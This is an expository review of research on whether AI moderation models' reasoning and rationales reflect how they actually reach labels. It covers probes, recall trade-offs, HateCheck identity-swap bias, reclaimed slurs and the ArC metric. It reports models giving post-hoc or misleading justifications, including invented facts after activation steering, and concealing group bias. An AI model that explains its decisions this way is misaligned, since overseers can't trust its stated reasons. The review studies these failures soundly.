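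Researchers choose the weights that work best on examples where they know the answer. In a toy case with two activations of 1.2 and −0.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = 0, the score is 0.96 − 0.25 = 0.71, which gives a probability of 0.67.

Na fitted a probe to the activations at the point where the guard gives its verdict and applied the same weights to an early and a middle token of the reasoning chain. The probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard decides on its verdict before it writes the chain.

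However, the earliest reading comes from a token that is already part of the chain. GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the traces used to train GuardReasoner, so the first few words may already make one label more likely. The probe can't show whether the post alone or those opening words settled the verdict.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that many answers settle partway through the reasoning. They measured how likely each answer was at the end of every reasoning step. Typically the model made several provisional guesses, then switched to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with almost no loss in performance. In a chain like this, the earlier steps may have produced the answer even though the later ones had no effect on it.

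A probe may also pick up something other than the verdict, such as the topic. For example, a probe that responds to violent words would give a steady reading on a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer, whatever the model had decided. Testing the probe on harmless posts about violent subjects could rule this out.

The probe may instead detect what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would not finally choose, a probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. Similarly, a probe on a guard model could be detecting that the word "harmful" will appear in the next sentence, perhaps as a label the guard then rejects.

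A steady average can also hide changes, because rises on some inputs can cancel falls on others. Chegini and colleagues tracked individual chains of reasoning by stopping the model after each token and making it answer. In one example, a model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Averaged over all the harmless messages wrongly labelled "unsafe", the probability rose steadily, even in a model they had fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Because these chains all ended in "unsafe", they probably show more upward movement than usual. Still, the rise is evidence that the label in these cases was not fixed at the start.

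### Probing before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took their measurement before the chain of thought began, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The kind closest to moderation asked whether a social action is acceptable.

They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For social actions, the AUC was above 0.99 in all five models. For logic puzzles, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning slightly lowered accuracy on social actions in four of the five models and raised it by 2.6 points in the other. On logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by as much as 24 points. The models seem to have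 judged social actions before reasoning and worked out many of the puzzles while reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models that decide whether to use a software tool: in some cases, a probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning.

An answer reached before the reasoning is written can still change. Cox and colleagues replaced reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, either with three dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, from the lowest of the five models to the highest.

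| Question | Chain replaced with dots | Chain altered to imply the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social action acceptable? | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Does this follow from the description? | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The models rarely needed a chain to judge a social action, but a misleading chain sometimes changed their judgment. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "formed before the CoT but held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer but may give it up. The same could be true of Na's guard. Resampling might not reveal this, because it produces only chains that the guard would write, and these seldom contradict its initial answer. In moderation, a model might start with the correct label, misread a pun while reasoning, and end with the wrong label. Its reasoning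 would then have caused the error, even if most of its other chains were unnecessary.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same distinction between a model that needs its reasoning chain and one whose answer can change when the chain is faulty. A guard model may not need the chain to choose a label but still change the label if the chain contains an error.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the early signal affects the answer. While the model wrote, they added the probe's direction to its activations to push it toward "yes" or "no". This often reversed the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. For example, a model that had rejected "telling on people" as inappropriate now described it as whistleblowing and approved of it. A chain can therefore be a coherent argument for an answer that the reasoning did not produce. But the researchers also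 changed the activations while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have been directly on the answer rather than through the reasoning.

The results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from the same family as OpenAI's moderation models. The probe was much weaker on three of the four tasks, and pushing the activations barely changed the answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason may work out more of the answer in the written chain. Na's guard was trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning traces, so its results may not apply to a model like gpt-oss-safeguard.

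### When few false alarms are allowed

A large service can't tolerate a high false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that its model flags. If it receives 10 million harmless posts a day, a 10% rate means a million wrongly flagged posts. Developers therefore often set a strict limit on this rate and measure how many harmful posts the model still catches. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of harmful posts the model catches when it may flag at most 1% of harmless ones.

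Chegini and colleagues measured this on nine safety datasets with reasoning switched on and off. For standard models, they changed the prompt. For models that reason by default, they inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model would answer immediately. They then compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" where the model gives its label. The table shows averages for six of the models, in percent.

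| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned as a guard | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

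Reasoning lowered recall in every row, and by a lot in four. Its effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The fine-tuned Llama gained 3.7 points from reasoning, but its training examples all contained reasoning, which may have made it worse at answering directly. Before fine-tuning, it was 80.0% accurate without reasoning, almost as accurate as the fine-tuned version was with reasoning. This fits Na's finding that a model can label just as well without reasoning if its training prepares it to.

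An invented example with 1,000 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones shows how reasoning can raise accuracy but lower recall at a strict limit. With reasoning, the model scores 80 of the harmful posts and 50 of the harmless ones above 0.5, and nearly all of these scores are around 0.99. Without reasoning, it scores 85 harmful posts and 120 harmless ones above 0.5, but the scores are spread out. At a threshold of 0.5, the model is more accurate with reasoning, making 70 mistakes instead of 135.

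If the developer can allow only 10 false alarms, the threshold with reasoning has to rise until 40 of the 50 harmless posts drop out. If the order of scores around 0.99 is close to random, four-fifths of the harmful posts drop out too, and recall falls to 16%. Without reasoning, 40 harmful posts and only 10 harmless ones might score above 0.85, for a recall of 40%.

Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of posts the model got wrong. Na points out that extreme scores alone wouldn't reduce recall, because squeezing all scores toward 0 and 1 leaves their order unchanged. Recall falls when confident mistakes rank alongside the clearest cases of abuse. A reasoning chain that ends by stating the verdict can produce such mistakes, because it makes the model certain even when the post is ambiguous.

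Na's figures are similar. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. LeanGuard is a different kind of model, so the gap can't be due to reasoning alone. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence of reasoning's effect because they tested one model with and without reasoning. Their results also show that reasoning can change a model's confidence, and so which posts it flags at a strict threshold, without changing many labels at the usual threshold. A service that deletes only high-scoring posts would delete different posts if it turned the reasoning off.

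Developers can recover some of the lost recall. When Chegini and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-14B's scores with and without reasoning, its accuracy was 81.8%, about the same as with reasoning, and its recall at the strict limit was 33.9%, higher than in either mode alone. With reasoning on, telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%.

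### Easy tests and unfamiliar policies

Na suggests that the F1 scores may be equal because moderation doesn't need written reasoning, or because the public tests are too easy for it to improve the score. Some of LeanGuard's results suggest that the tests are easy. It came within a point of the published GuardReasoner-1B with a quarter of the training data, and matched it while reading at most 512 tokens of each conversation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that, on questions that mainly require recall, probes could predict a model's answer from the start of its reasoning. On harder questions, the answer emerged gradually as the model reasoned.

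The claim is also narrower than the title of Na's paper suggests. It covers chains of thought that models learn through fine-tuning, and the largest reasoning guard had 3 billion parameters. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy takes several steps to apply, when its rules interact, or when the model has to look something up. The results don't contradict the gains from prompts like PIC, which guide a general-purpose model in interpreting comments that rely on implication.

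Sreedhar and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter guard model, which uses reasoning, with a version trained on labels alone. On standard safety tests, F1 was 0.841 with reasoning and 0.832 without. The difference was larger on custom policies, which the models first received at test time, with scores of 0.878 and 0.845. Nearly all of this gain came from CoSA, a dataset whose policies can contradict the usual rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. F1 there was 0.882 with reasoning and 0.818 without. On the other dataset, with rules such as a ban on financial advice, the scores were 0.876 and 0.871.

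A version trained to write a single sentence of reasoning matched the full version on the standard tests but did worse on custom policies, with an F1 of 0.854. This would make sense if reasoning helps a model override the rules it learned in training. However, reasoning gave NVIDIA's later Nemotron guard no average gain on custom policies.

### Models that never write reasons

Some newer systems accept a written policy but give no reasons. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two of them, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Both return a choice or a probability instead of generated text. The name "System One" comes from psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgment.

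One of their tests, PluRule, asks whether a Reddit comment breaks its community's rules and, if so, which rule. Half of the comments break none, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Jev scored 48.4% when given the full set of rules and 53.6% when also given similar comments that moderators had already judged. PluRule's creators had reported scores of 54.1% for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort and 55.0% at high effort. Greater effort added less than one point for GPT-5.2, while past decisions added about five for Jev. Jev has no reasoning mode, so this comparison can't show how much reasoning would help it, but it suggests that examples of how a community applies its rules may help more than extra reasoning.

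Jev's confidence was also useful for deciding which posts need human review. On a set of posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev, when given past decisions, was at least 80% confident about 72% of the posts and labelled 94% of those correctly.

Na acknowledges that people who audit a moderation system still want reasons, and suggests using a label-only encoder for every decision and generating a rationale only when someone asks for one. This would take far less computation than reasoning about every post, but every rationale would be written after the decision by a model that had not made it.

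## Do rationales name the features that change the label?

Swapping the identity group in a sentence is a convenient way to check whether a rationale names what changed the label. If a model labels a sentence hateful when it is about Muslims but not when it is about women, the group's name made the difference, and a faithful rationale would have to reveal that.

### One sentence, seven groups

Such identity swaps usually use sentences from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 29 tests based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover hateful content, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: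 women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Five annotators checked each sentence in HateCheck, and Röttger and colleagues kept the 3,728 with near-unanimous labels. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A wrong label on a HateCheck sentence is therefore harder to excuse as a matter of opinion than one on "Stop confusing liberals with facts".

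One classifier correctly labelled only 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. A classifier with the same design but different training data did worst on sentences about disabled people, which suggests that the training data caused these weaknesses. Perspective API scored about 80% for every group.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent language models for the same gap and also collected the models' reasons. They used the 421 templates (325 hateful, 96 harmless) that exist in identical form for all seven groups, which gave them 2,947 sentences.

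### Measuring the gap

Their measure, excess error, compares a group with the other six on the same template. Let e be 1 if the model mislabels a sentence and 0 if it is right:

excess error = average over templates of (e for the group − mean e for the other six groups)

Suppose a model recognises "I have so much disdain for these people" as hateful for every group except women. The template then scores 1 − 0 = 1 for women. For each of the remaining groups it scores 0 − 1/6 = −1/6, because the model made a mistake on one of the six groups used for comparison. If the model misses a template for all seven groups, the template scores 0 for each. Excess error therefore measures unequal treatment, not how much hate speech a model misses overall.

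The table shows the results for hateful sentences about women. Balanced accuracy, which covers all of HateCheck, is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess missed hate, women (percentage points) | Templates missed for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 30 |
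| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 2 |

Hy4 missed 30 templates for women and 15 for immigrants, and its published scores imply only 3 misses for the other five groups combined. The six groups other than women therefore average 18/6 = 3 misses, which makes the excess for women (30 − 3) / 325, or 8.3%.

Balanced accuracy does not reveal this. The least accurate model, MiniMax, had the smallest gap. Hy4's 30 mistakes affect 1.2% of the 2,563 hateful sentences in HateCheck, so they lower its balanced accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. But a researcher who used Hy4 to compare how much abuse different groups receive would undercount abuse of women.

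The 95% confidence interval for Hy4's gap runs from 5.4 to 11.2 points. It is probably somewhat too narrow because it treats the templates as independent. Some templates are misspelled versions of others, and when Hy4 missed one version, it tended to miss the other too.

### Different reasons for the same words

Wang and Song then compared the reasons a model gave for labelling sentences built from the same template. In each row below, the model labelled the sentence about women non-hateful and the sentence about trans people hateful.

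| Template and model | Reason given for women | Reason given for trans people |
|---|---|---|
| "I really can't stand [group] like you." (Hy4) | "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" | "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" |
| "I have so much disdain for these [group]." (DeepSeek) | "does not include a protected characteristic target" | "hate speech targeting a protected group" |
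| "I really am just going to murder that [person]." (GLM) | "hyperbolic expression of frustration targeting an individual" | "explicit threat of violence targeting a trans person" |

To count such cases, they searched the rationales for set phrases. A template counted if the rationale for women called the remark personal or denied that it attacked a group, while the rationale for at least one other group mentioned that group's protected status. This happened in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6.

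Part of this contrast follows from the labels. A rationale for a non-hateful label has to explain why the sentence isn't hate speech, and the obvious explanation is that it doesn't attack a protected group. Hy4 gave this kind of reason for 60% of the hateful sentences it missed about immigrants, not much below the 73% for women. The results for women differ mainly in how often Hy4 missed the hate.

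"Woman" is also a more ordinary word than the names of the other groups. "That woman" may simply refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to an identity, so a personal reading is a little more natural for women. This can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening." Running the templates with "men" would show whether any common gender word has this effect.

Other results in the study cast doubt on the stated reasons. All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." and "She should be killed." HateCheck counts these as non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but the models labelled them hateful. GLM labelled a threat to murder "that woman" non-hateful on the grounds that it was aimed at an individual, yet it labelled "She should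 be killed" hateful, although that is aimed at an individual too. The two sentences differ in other ways, so comparing them proves little about the label on the threat, but it does show that GLM doesn't treat every attack on an individual as non-hateful.

### What one rationale can't reveal

Wang and Song treat the rationales as a model's stated criteria and don't claim that they describe its internal workings. The identity swap shows that the word "women" changed the label, but not how. The word may have led the model to read the sentence as a personal remark, and that reading may have produced the label. Or the word may have led directly to "non-hateful", with the personal reading added only to justify the label.

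Hy4's rationale for the first sentence in the table was that it expressed personal dislike of an individual. A moderator who saw only that rationale would probably accept it. The rationale doesn't mention that Hy4 would have called the same sentence hateful if it had been about trans people, and it could hardly do so, because Hy4 labelled each sentence separately. The bias is visible only when someone compares the two decisions. The models' confidence scores don't reveal it either, because they were no lower for mistakes about women than for mistakes about other groups.

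The order of the output matters for deciding between the two explanations. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, in that order, so a model that complied wrote the reason too late for it to influence the label. However, Wang and Song left each model's reasoning setting at its default, so some models may have written a chain of thought before the label. The personal reading could have affected the label in those cases, but the analysis covers only the brief reasons. A simple check would be to ask for the reason first, with other reasoning turned off. One could also give the model the reading "this attacks women as a group" before it labels the sentence, and see whether the label changes.

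Reasoning before choosing a label may not make the labels fairer. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models pairs of personal profiles that differed only in sex or race, and asked them to predict income, reoffending or missed credit payments. With reasoning turned off, the two profiles received different answers in 688 of 41,404 pairs. With reasoning on, this rose to 3,576. Reasoning removed 620 of the original differences but created 3,508 new ones.

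Not all of these new differences are signs of prejudice. The overall gap between the groups changed by at most 3.5 percentage points and shrank about as often as it grew, so many of the differences must have cancelled out. A long chain of thought may reach a different conclusion after any small change to a profile. Changing an irrelevant detail would show how often that happens.

Models can also have a consistent bias without mentioning it in their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision.

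### Adding a definition

The original prompt didn't define hate speech, so the models might have applied a definition that excludes attacks on women. Wang and Song reran the 2,947 sentences with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. That definition covers abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it, and lists sex as a protected characteristic.

The gap for women remained, going from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. The drops for Hy4 and DeepSeek were within the margin of error, but so is a true reduction of about four points, so the definition may have helped somewhat. The rationales still followed the old pattern in 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses and 8 of DeepSeek's 9.

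DeepSeek used the definition to justify its label, writing that the threat to murder "that woman" showed violent intent toward her but did not target her for belonging to a protected group. This is a fair reading of the definition, which requires that motive. But DeepSeek labeled the same threat hateful for all six other groups, though those versions contain no more evidence of motive.

For immigrants, the definition made matters worse. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and explained that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups". (HateCheck's designers include immigrants under national origin.)

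This explanation is much better supported than the ones about women. Only the definition in the prompt changed, the labels changed too, and the rationales cited the definition. Adding "immigration status" to the list would test the explanation further. If it is correct, Hy4 should then catch the 13 sentences again. The same model's rationales can therefore name the cause of one kind of mistake but omit the cause of another.

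### Topics that trigger false alarms

In their study of harmless comments that models label toxic, Wang and colleagues also looked for topics that the models themselves generated. The models' explanations were too generic to use, so the researchers asked an indirect question.

Researchers took comments of fewer than ten words, without offensive terms, that a model had wrongly flagged. They then asked the same model who had most likely written each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better," GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated argument on an online forum, although the comment doesn't mention a forum.

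An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, measured how close each topic was to the comment and to the imagined scenario:

gap = similarity of topic to scenario − similarity of topic to comment

index = share of gaps above zero − share of gaps below zero

In an invented example, the scenario is closer to politics than the comment is in 80% of false alarms and further away in 20%, so the index for politics is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A high index could just mean that the model associates all online comments with politics, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the index for comments that the model had correctly let through, and subtracted it. If this second index is 0.25, the contrast is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

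Debate, conspiracy and politics had a strongly positive contrast in all three models, while education had a negative contrast and racial topics had a contrast mostly close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo made the fewest false alarms but had the strongest contrast on debate, conspiracy and politics.

These results are correlations. The hostile tone of "Silence would suit you better." might lead a model both to flag the comment and to generate a heated argument as its setting. To test whether topics affect labels, Wang and colleagues ran the experiment with short introductions, in which comments attributed to "a Republican" drew more false alarms than those attributed to "a Democrat". The introductions also included a politician and a colleague. The table shows the percentage of the same 5,000 harmless comments that each model flagged.

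| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented" | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| "In a discussion about workplace, a colleague commented" | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| "In a discussion about something, someone commented" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |

The political introduction nearly doubled GPT-3.5's false alarms, from 49 comments to 94. The effect was smaller in the other two models, and the workplace introduction made Llama flag fewer comments than the neutral one did. Each introduction changes both the topic and the speaker, so the speaker being a politician may matter more than the political topic. In every model, the great majority of comments kept their label regardless of the introduction.

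An imagined scenario is a sample of what the model associates with a comment, and it can suggest influences that no rationale mentions. Wang and colleagues don't treat it as the model's reason for a label. They use the introductions to test those influences by counting labels, so the result doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself. The experiment didn't include rationales. If it had, one could count how many of GPT-3.5's additional false alarms came with a rationale that mentioned the politician.

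### Reclaimed slurs and the written policy

The choice of test sentences can also make false alarms look like bias against a group. In Wang and Song's study, GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. HateCheck has such sentences for only some groups.

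Chance and Chang audited how well moderation systems handle three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author also belonged to that community. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses and the rest were derogatory.

The systems agreed poorly with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the n-word, where almost every system scored below zero. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, both with definitions added to the prompt.

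The decisions often seemed to conflict with the systems' written policies. Llama Guard 3's policy bans content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for personal characteristics. Affectionate use of a slur within a group doesn't do that, but the model still flagged many reclaimed uses, especially of the n-word and the slur for gay men, and labeled them hate, the same category it gave derogatory posts. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its documentation lists hate speech as a harm but doesn't define it, and its output names no category, so a user can't tell which rule it applied.

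These conflicts are less clear than they look, because the right label depends on who is speaking. The annotators assumed that the speaker belonged to the community, but a model that receives only the text may treat the speaker as an outsider. Llama Guard 3 could therefore be applying its policy correctly but misidentifying the speaker. WildGuard is also designed mainly for chatbot requests, not social media posts.

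### Reasons in the words of the policy

Five of the systems also explained their labels, and the baseline prompt asked for the label before the reasoning. Chance and Chang looked for the words most typical of the explanations for each label. Under the baseline prompt, some explanations cited emojis and hashtags in the post, or power relations between speaker and target. For reclaimed uses of the slur for gay men, the models mentioned LGBTQ people without being prompted. For the n-word, they used the words "communities" and "empowerment" but did not name Black people as the community until the prompt mentioned in-group use.

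When the prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", the explanations repeated those words for all three slurs and lost much of what had distinguished one slur from another. "Reclamatory", another word from the new prompt, became one of the most typical words in explanations of derogatory labels. Chance and Chang conclude that the models used the definitions as vocabulary to justify any decision, not to tell the two uses apart. But they acknowledge that a word count ignores negation. An explanation containing "this use is not reclamatory" adds to the count for that word, but may be applying the definition correctly.

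The labels are better evidence of whether the definitions helped. The definitions improved F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat, where most label changes were for the worse. A rationale that uses a policy's words is therefore not evidence that the policy improved the decision.

Because ShieldGemma returns a probability instead of reasons, the effect of a new rule is easy to measure. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the slur for women, the probability fell more for derogatory posts. F1 for recognising reclaimed use still rose from 0.45 to 0.64, because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts and now flagged fewer posts of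 both kinds. The model had mostly become more lenient toward slurs, which a platform that looked only at F1 would mistake for learning the exception.

For the models that write text, the new prompt changed the definitions and also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had done. The baseline prompt lacked this instruction, so some of the improvement may come from the assumption alone. Testing a prompt with the assumption but without the definitions would show how much.

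## Do the stated reasons agree with one another, the post and the policy?

A rationale can use all the right policy terms and still contradict itself, misdescribe the post or cite a rule that doesn't exist. Researchers can catch these faults by comparing the rationale with the post and the policy, mostly without editing the post or examining the model's activations. A moderator shouldn't rely on a rationale that fails these checks. But a rationale can pass them by arguing well for a label the model reached in some other way.

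### Asking whether the reasons are enough

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the label. Its criterion, Argument-based Consistency (ArC), comes from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. ArC measures whether the reasons are relevant to the label and sufficient to support it. A 2025 version of the paper called the criterion "human-aligned faithfulness". The new name is more accurate, because ArC doesn't test what led the model to its label.

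The method has three stages:

1. **Justify.** The model labels a text and lists its reasons. The prompt says that these must be non-redundant and jointly sufficient.
2. **Uphold the reasons.** The model receives the text, the label and the full list of reasons, and has to say whether the label needs any further reason. One prompt covers reasons found in the text, and another covers reasons based on outside information.
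3. **Uphold the label.** If the label was "toxic", the model receives one reason at a time and has to say whether it needs more. If the label was "non-toxic", the model receives the list with one reason missing and answers the same question.

An ideal model would need nothing more at the second stage. At the third, it would treat each reason on its own as enough for a toxic label, but an incomplete list of reasons as not enough for a non-toxic one. The table shows how ArC's five dimensions correspond to its six metrics.

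| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundant relevance | Strength of support | How confidently the model writes its reasons, and how close they are in meaning to the text | High |
| Non-redundant relevance | Diversity in support | How much the reasons differ from one another, weighted by confidence | High |
| Reliance on the text | Unused internal information | How confident and how new any added reasons from the text are | Low |
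| Reliance on outside knowledge | Unused external information | The same for added reasons from outside the text | Low |
| Individual sufficiency | Reason sufficiency | How confidently the model accepts one reason as enough, without adding new ones | High |
| Individual necessity | Reason necessity | How confidently the model asks for more when a reason is missing, and supplies a similar one | High |

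All six metrics use the model's confidence, which Mothilal and colleagues calculate from the probability of each token. For a reason with tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, written in response to a prompt x:

U = Σ wᵢ × (−log p(zᵢ | x, earlier tokens))

C = e^(−U)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. A token has a larger weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence more, as measured by a separate similarity model. Suppose a reason has three tokens, "It insults them", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Then U is about 0.48 and the confidence C is about 0.62. C is lower than the simple average of the probabilities, 0.73, because "insults" has the largest weight and the lowest probability.

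High confidence means only that the model assigned the wording a high probability. A stock sentence such as "This comment perpetuates harmful stereotypes" could receive high confidence for hundreds of posts, whether or not it was true of them. Strength of support is weighted 80% on confidence and only 20% on similarity to the text. To check the measure, the researchers swapped reasons between texts, and strength of support fell by 17%. However, they had assumed that swapping halved the reasons' confidence, which must account for part of the drop.

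They tested four models on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. Most of the texts were toxic. The table gives the range across datasets for three of the models.

| Model | Full list accepted as enough | Single reason accepted as enough | Reason sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 89–98% | 8–30% | 0.06–0.14 |
| Llama-8B | 34–67% | 73–81% | 0.34–0.38 |
| Ministral-8B | about 0% | about 0% | 0.04 |

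Llama-70B upheld its full list of reasons on over 90% of texts in nearly every test, but usually rejected single reasons as insufficient. Llama-8B did the reverse and had the best average sufficiency score, 0.363. More than half of the replies about single reasons from Ministral-8B and the smallest model, Llama-3B, didn't answer the question and instead gave something irrelevant, such as repeating that the text was toxic.

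The sufficiency score multiplies three numbers:

sufficiency = w × confidence in the answer × (1 − informativeness of added reasons)

The weight w is 1 if the model rates the reason as sufficient, 0.5 if its answer is doubtful and 0.1 if it rates the reason as insufficient. An insufficient rating therefore caps the score at 0.1, which explains most of Llama-70B's low scores. Llama-8B lost points because it often rated a reason as sufficient and then added more reasons. The product of the first two factors averaged 0.606 and the informativeness of the added reasons averaged 0.425, which gives roughly 0.606 × (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.35.

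The averages can be misleading without the number of texts they are based on. Llama-70B has the worst scores for unused information, although its replies rarely included a request for more information. The metric covers only replies with added reasons, which on one dataset meant 49 of 1,023 texts.

ArC avoids the difficulty of editing toxic posts, but each stage is a new conversation. The later prompts already label the text as toxic and don't identify the reasons as the model's own. In effect, the model reviews someone's argument for a label it has been given.

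If the word "liberals" alone led a model to label the comment about liberals and facts toxic, the unfaithful reason "it belittles people's intelligence" could still pass this review. The true reason, "it contains the word 'liberals'", would fail, because a sensible reviewer would ask for a better one. Mothilal and colleagues accept that consistency may not be sufficient for faithfulness, because the model's internal process may differ from its explanation. They call consistency a necessary condition, but this example suggests that ArC's version isn't necessary, because a faithful reason can fail it.

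### Must each reason be enough on its own?

Llama-70B's low scores count as a failure only if every reason for a toxic label should be sufficient by itself. Mothilal and colleagues defend this requirement on safety grounds. They argue that if swearing at someone were not enough for a toxic label without some further harm, a moderator would have to let plainly abusive posts through. They add that a sufficient reason need not cover everything wrong with the text.

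The premise works well when the stated reason is strong. One text in the data denies that Muslims have a right to freedom of religion and compares Islam to the religion of "satanists or nazis". The stated reason was that the text denies a whole group a basic human right. That would be enough under most hate speech policies, yet Llama-8B's answer was that another reason was needed.

Weak cues are different because they may count only in combination. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme of a man holding a bottle of bleach, with one caption saying that it is time for your medicine and another saying "I hear it kills the virus." The bottle and the captions are each harmless alone, but together they suggest drinking bleach to treat COVID-19. If a model listed them as separate reasons, it would be right to reject each as insufficient, but ArC would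 penalise it for doing so.

The model could instead write one reason, that the meme presents bleach as a medicine, and this would be enough. The sufficiency score therefore depends partly on how a model divides its argument into numbered points. It also depends on the policy, since under a rule against repeated personal attacks a moderator would need to point to at least two insults.

The prompts make the result harder to interpret. Under the first prompt, the model must give non-redundant reasons that are jointly sufficient. Strictly, if each reason were sufficient alone, all the others would be redundant. ArC measures redundancy as similarity in meaning, so two different insults don't count as redundant, but the prompt doesn't include this definition. A model that followed the instruction literally would list reasons that are sufficient only together, then correctly reject each one at the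 third stage.

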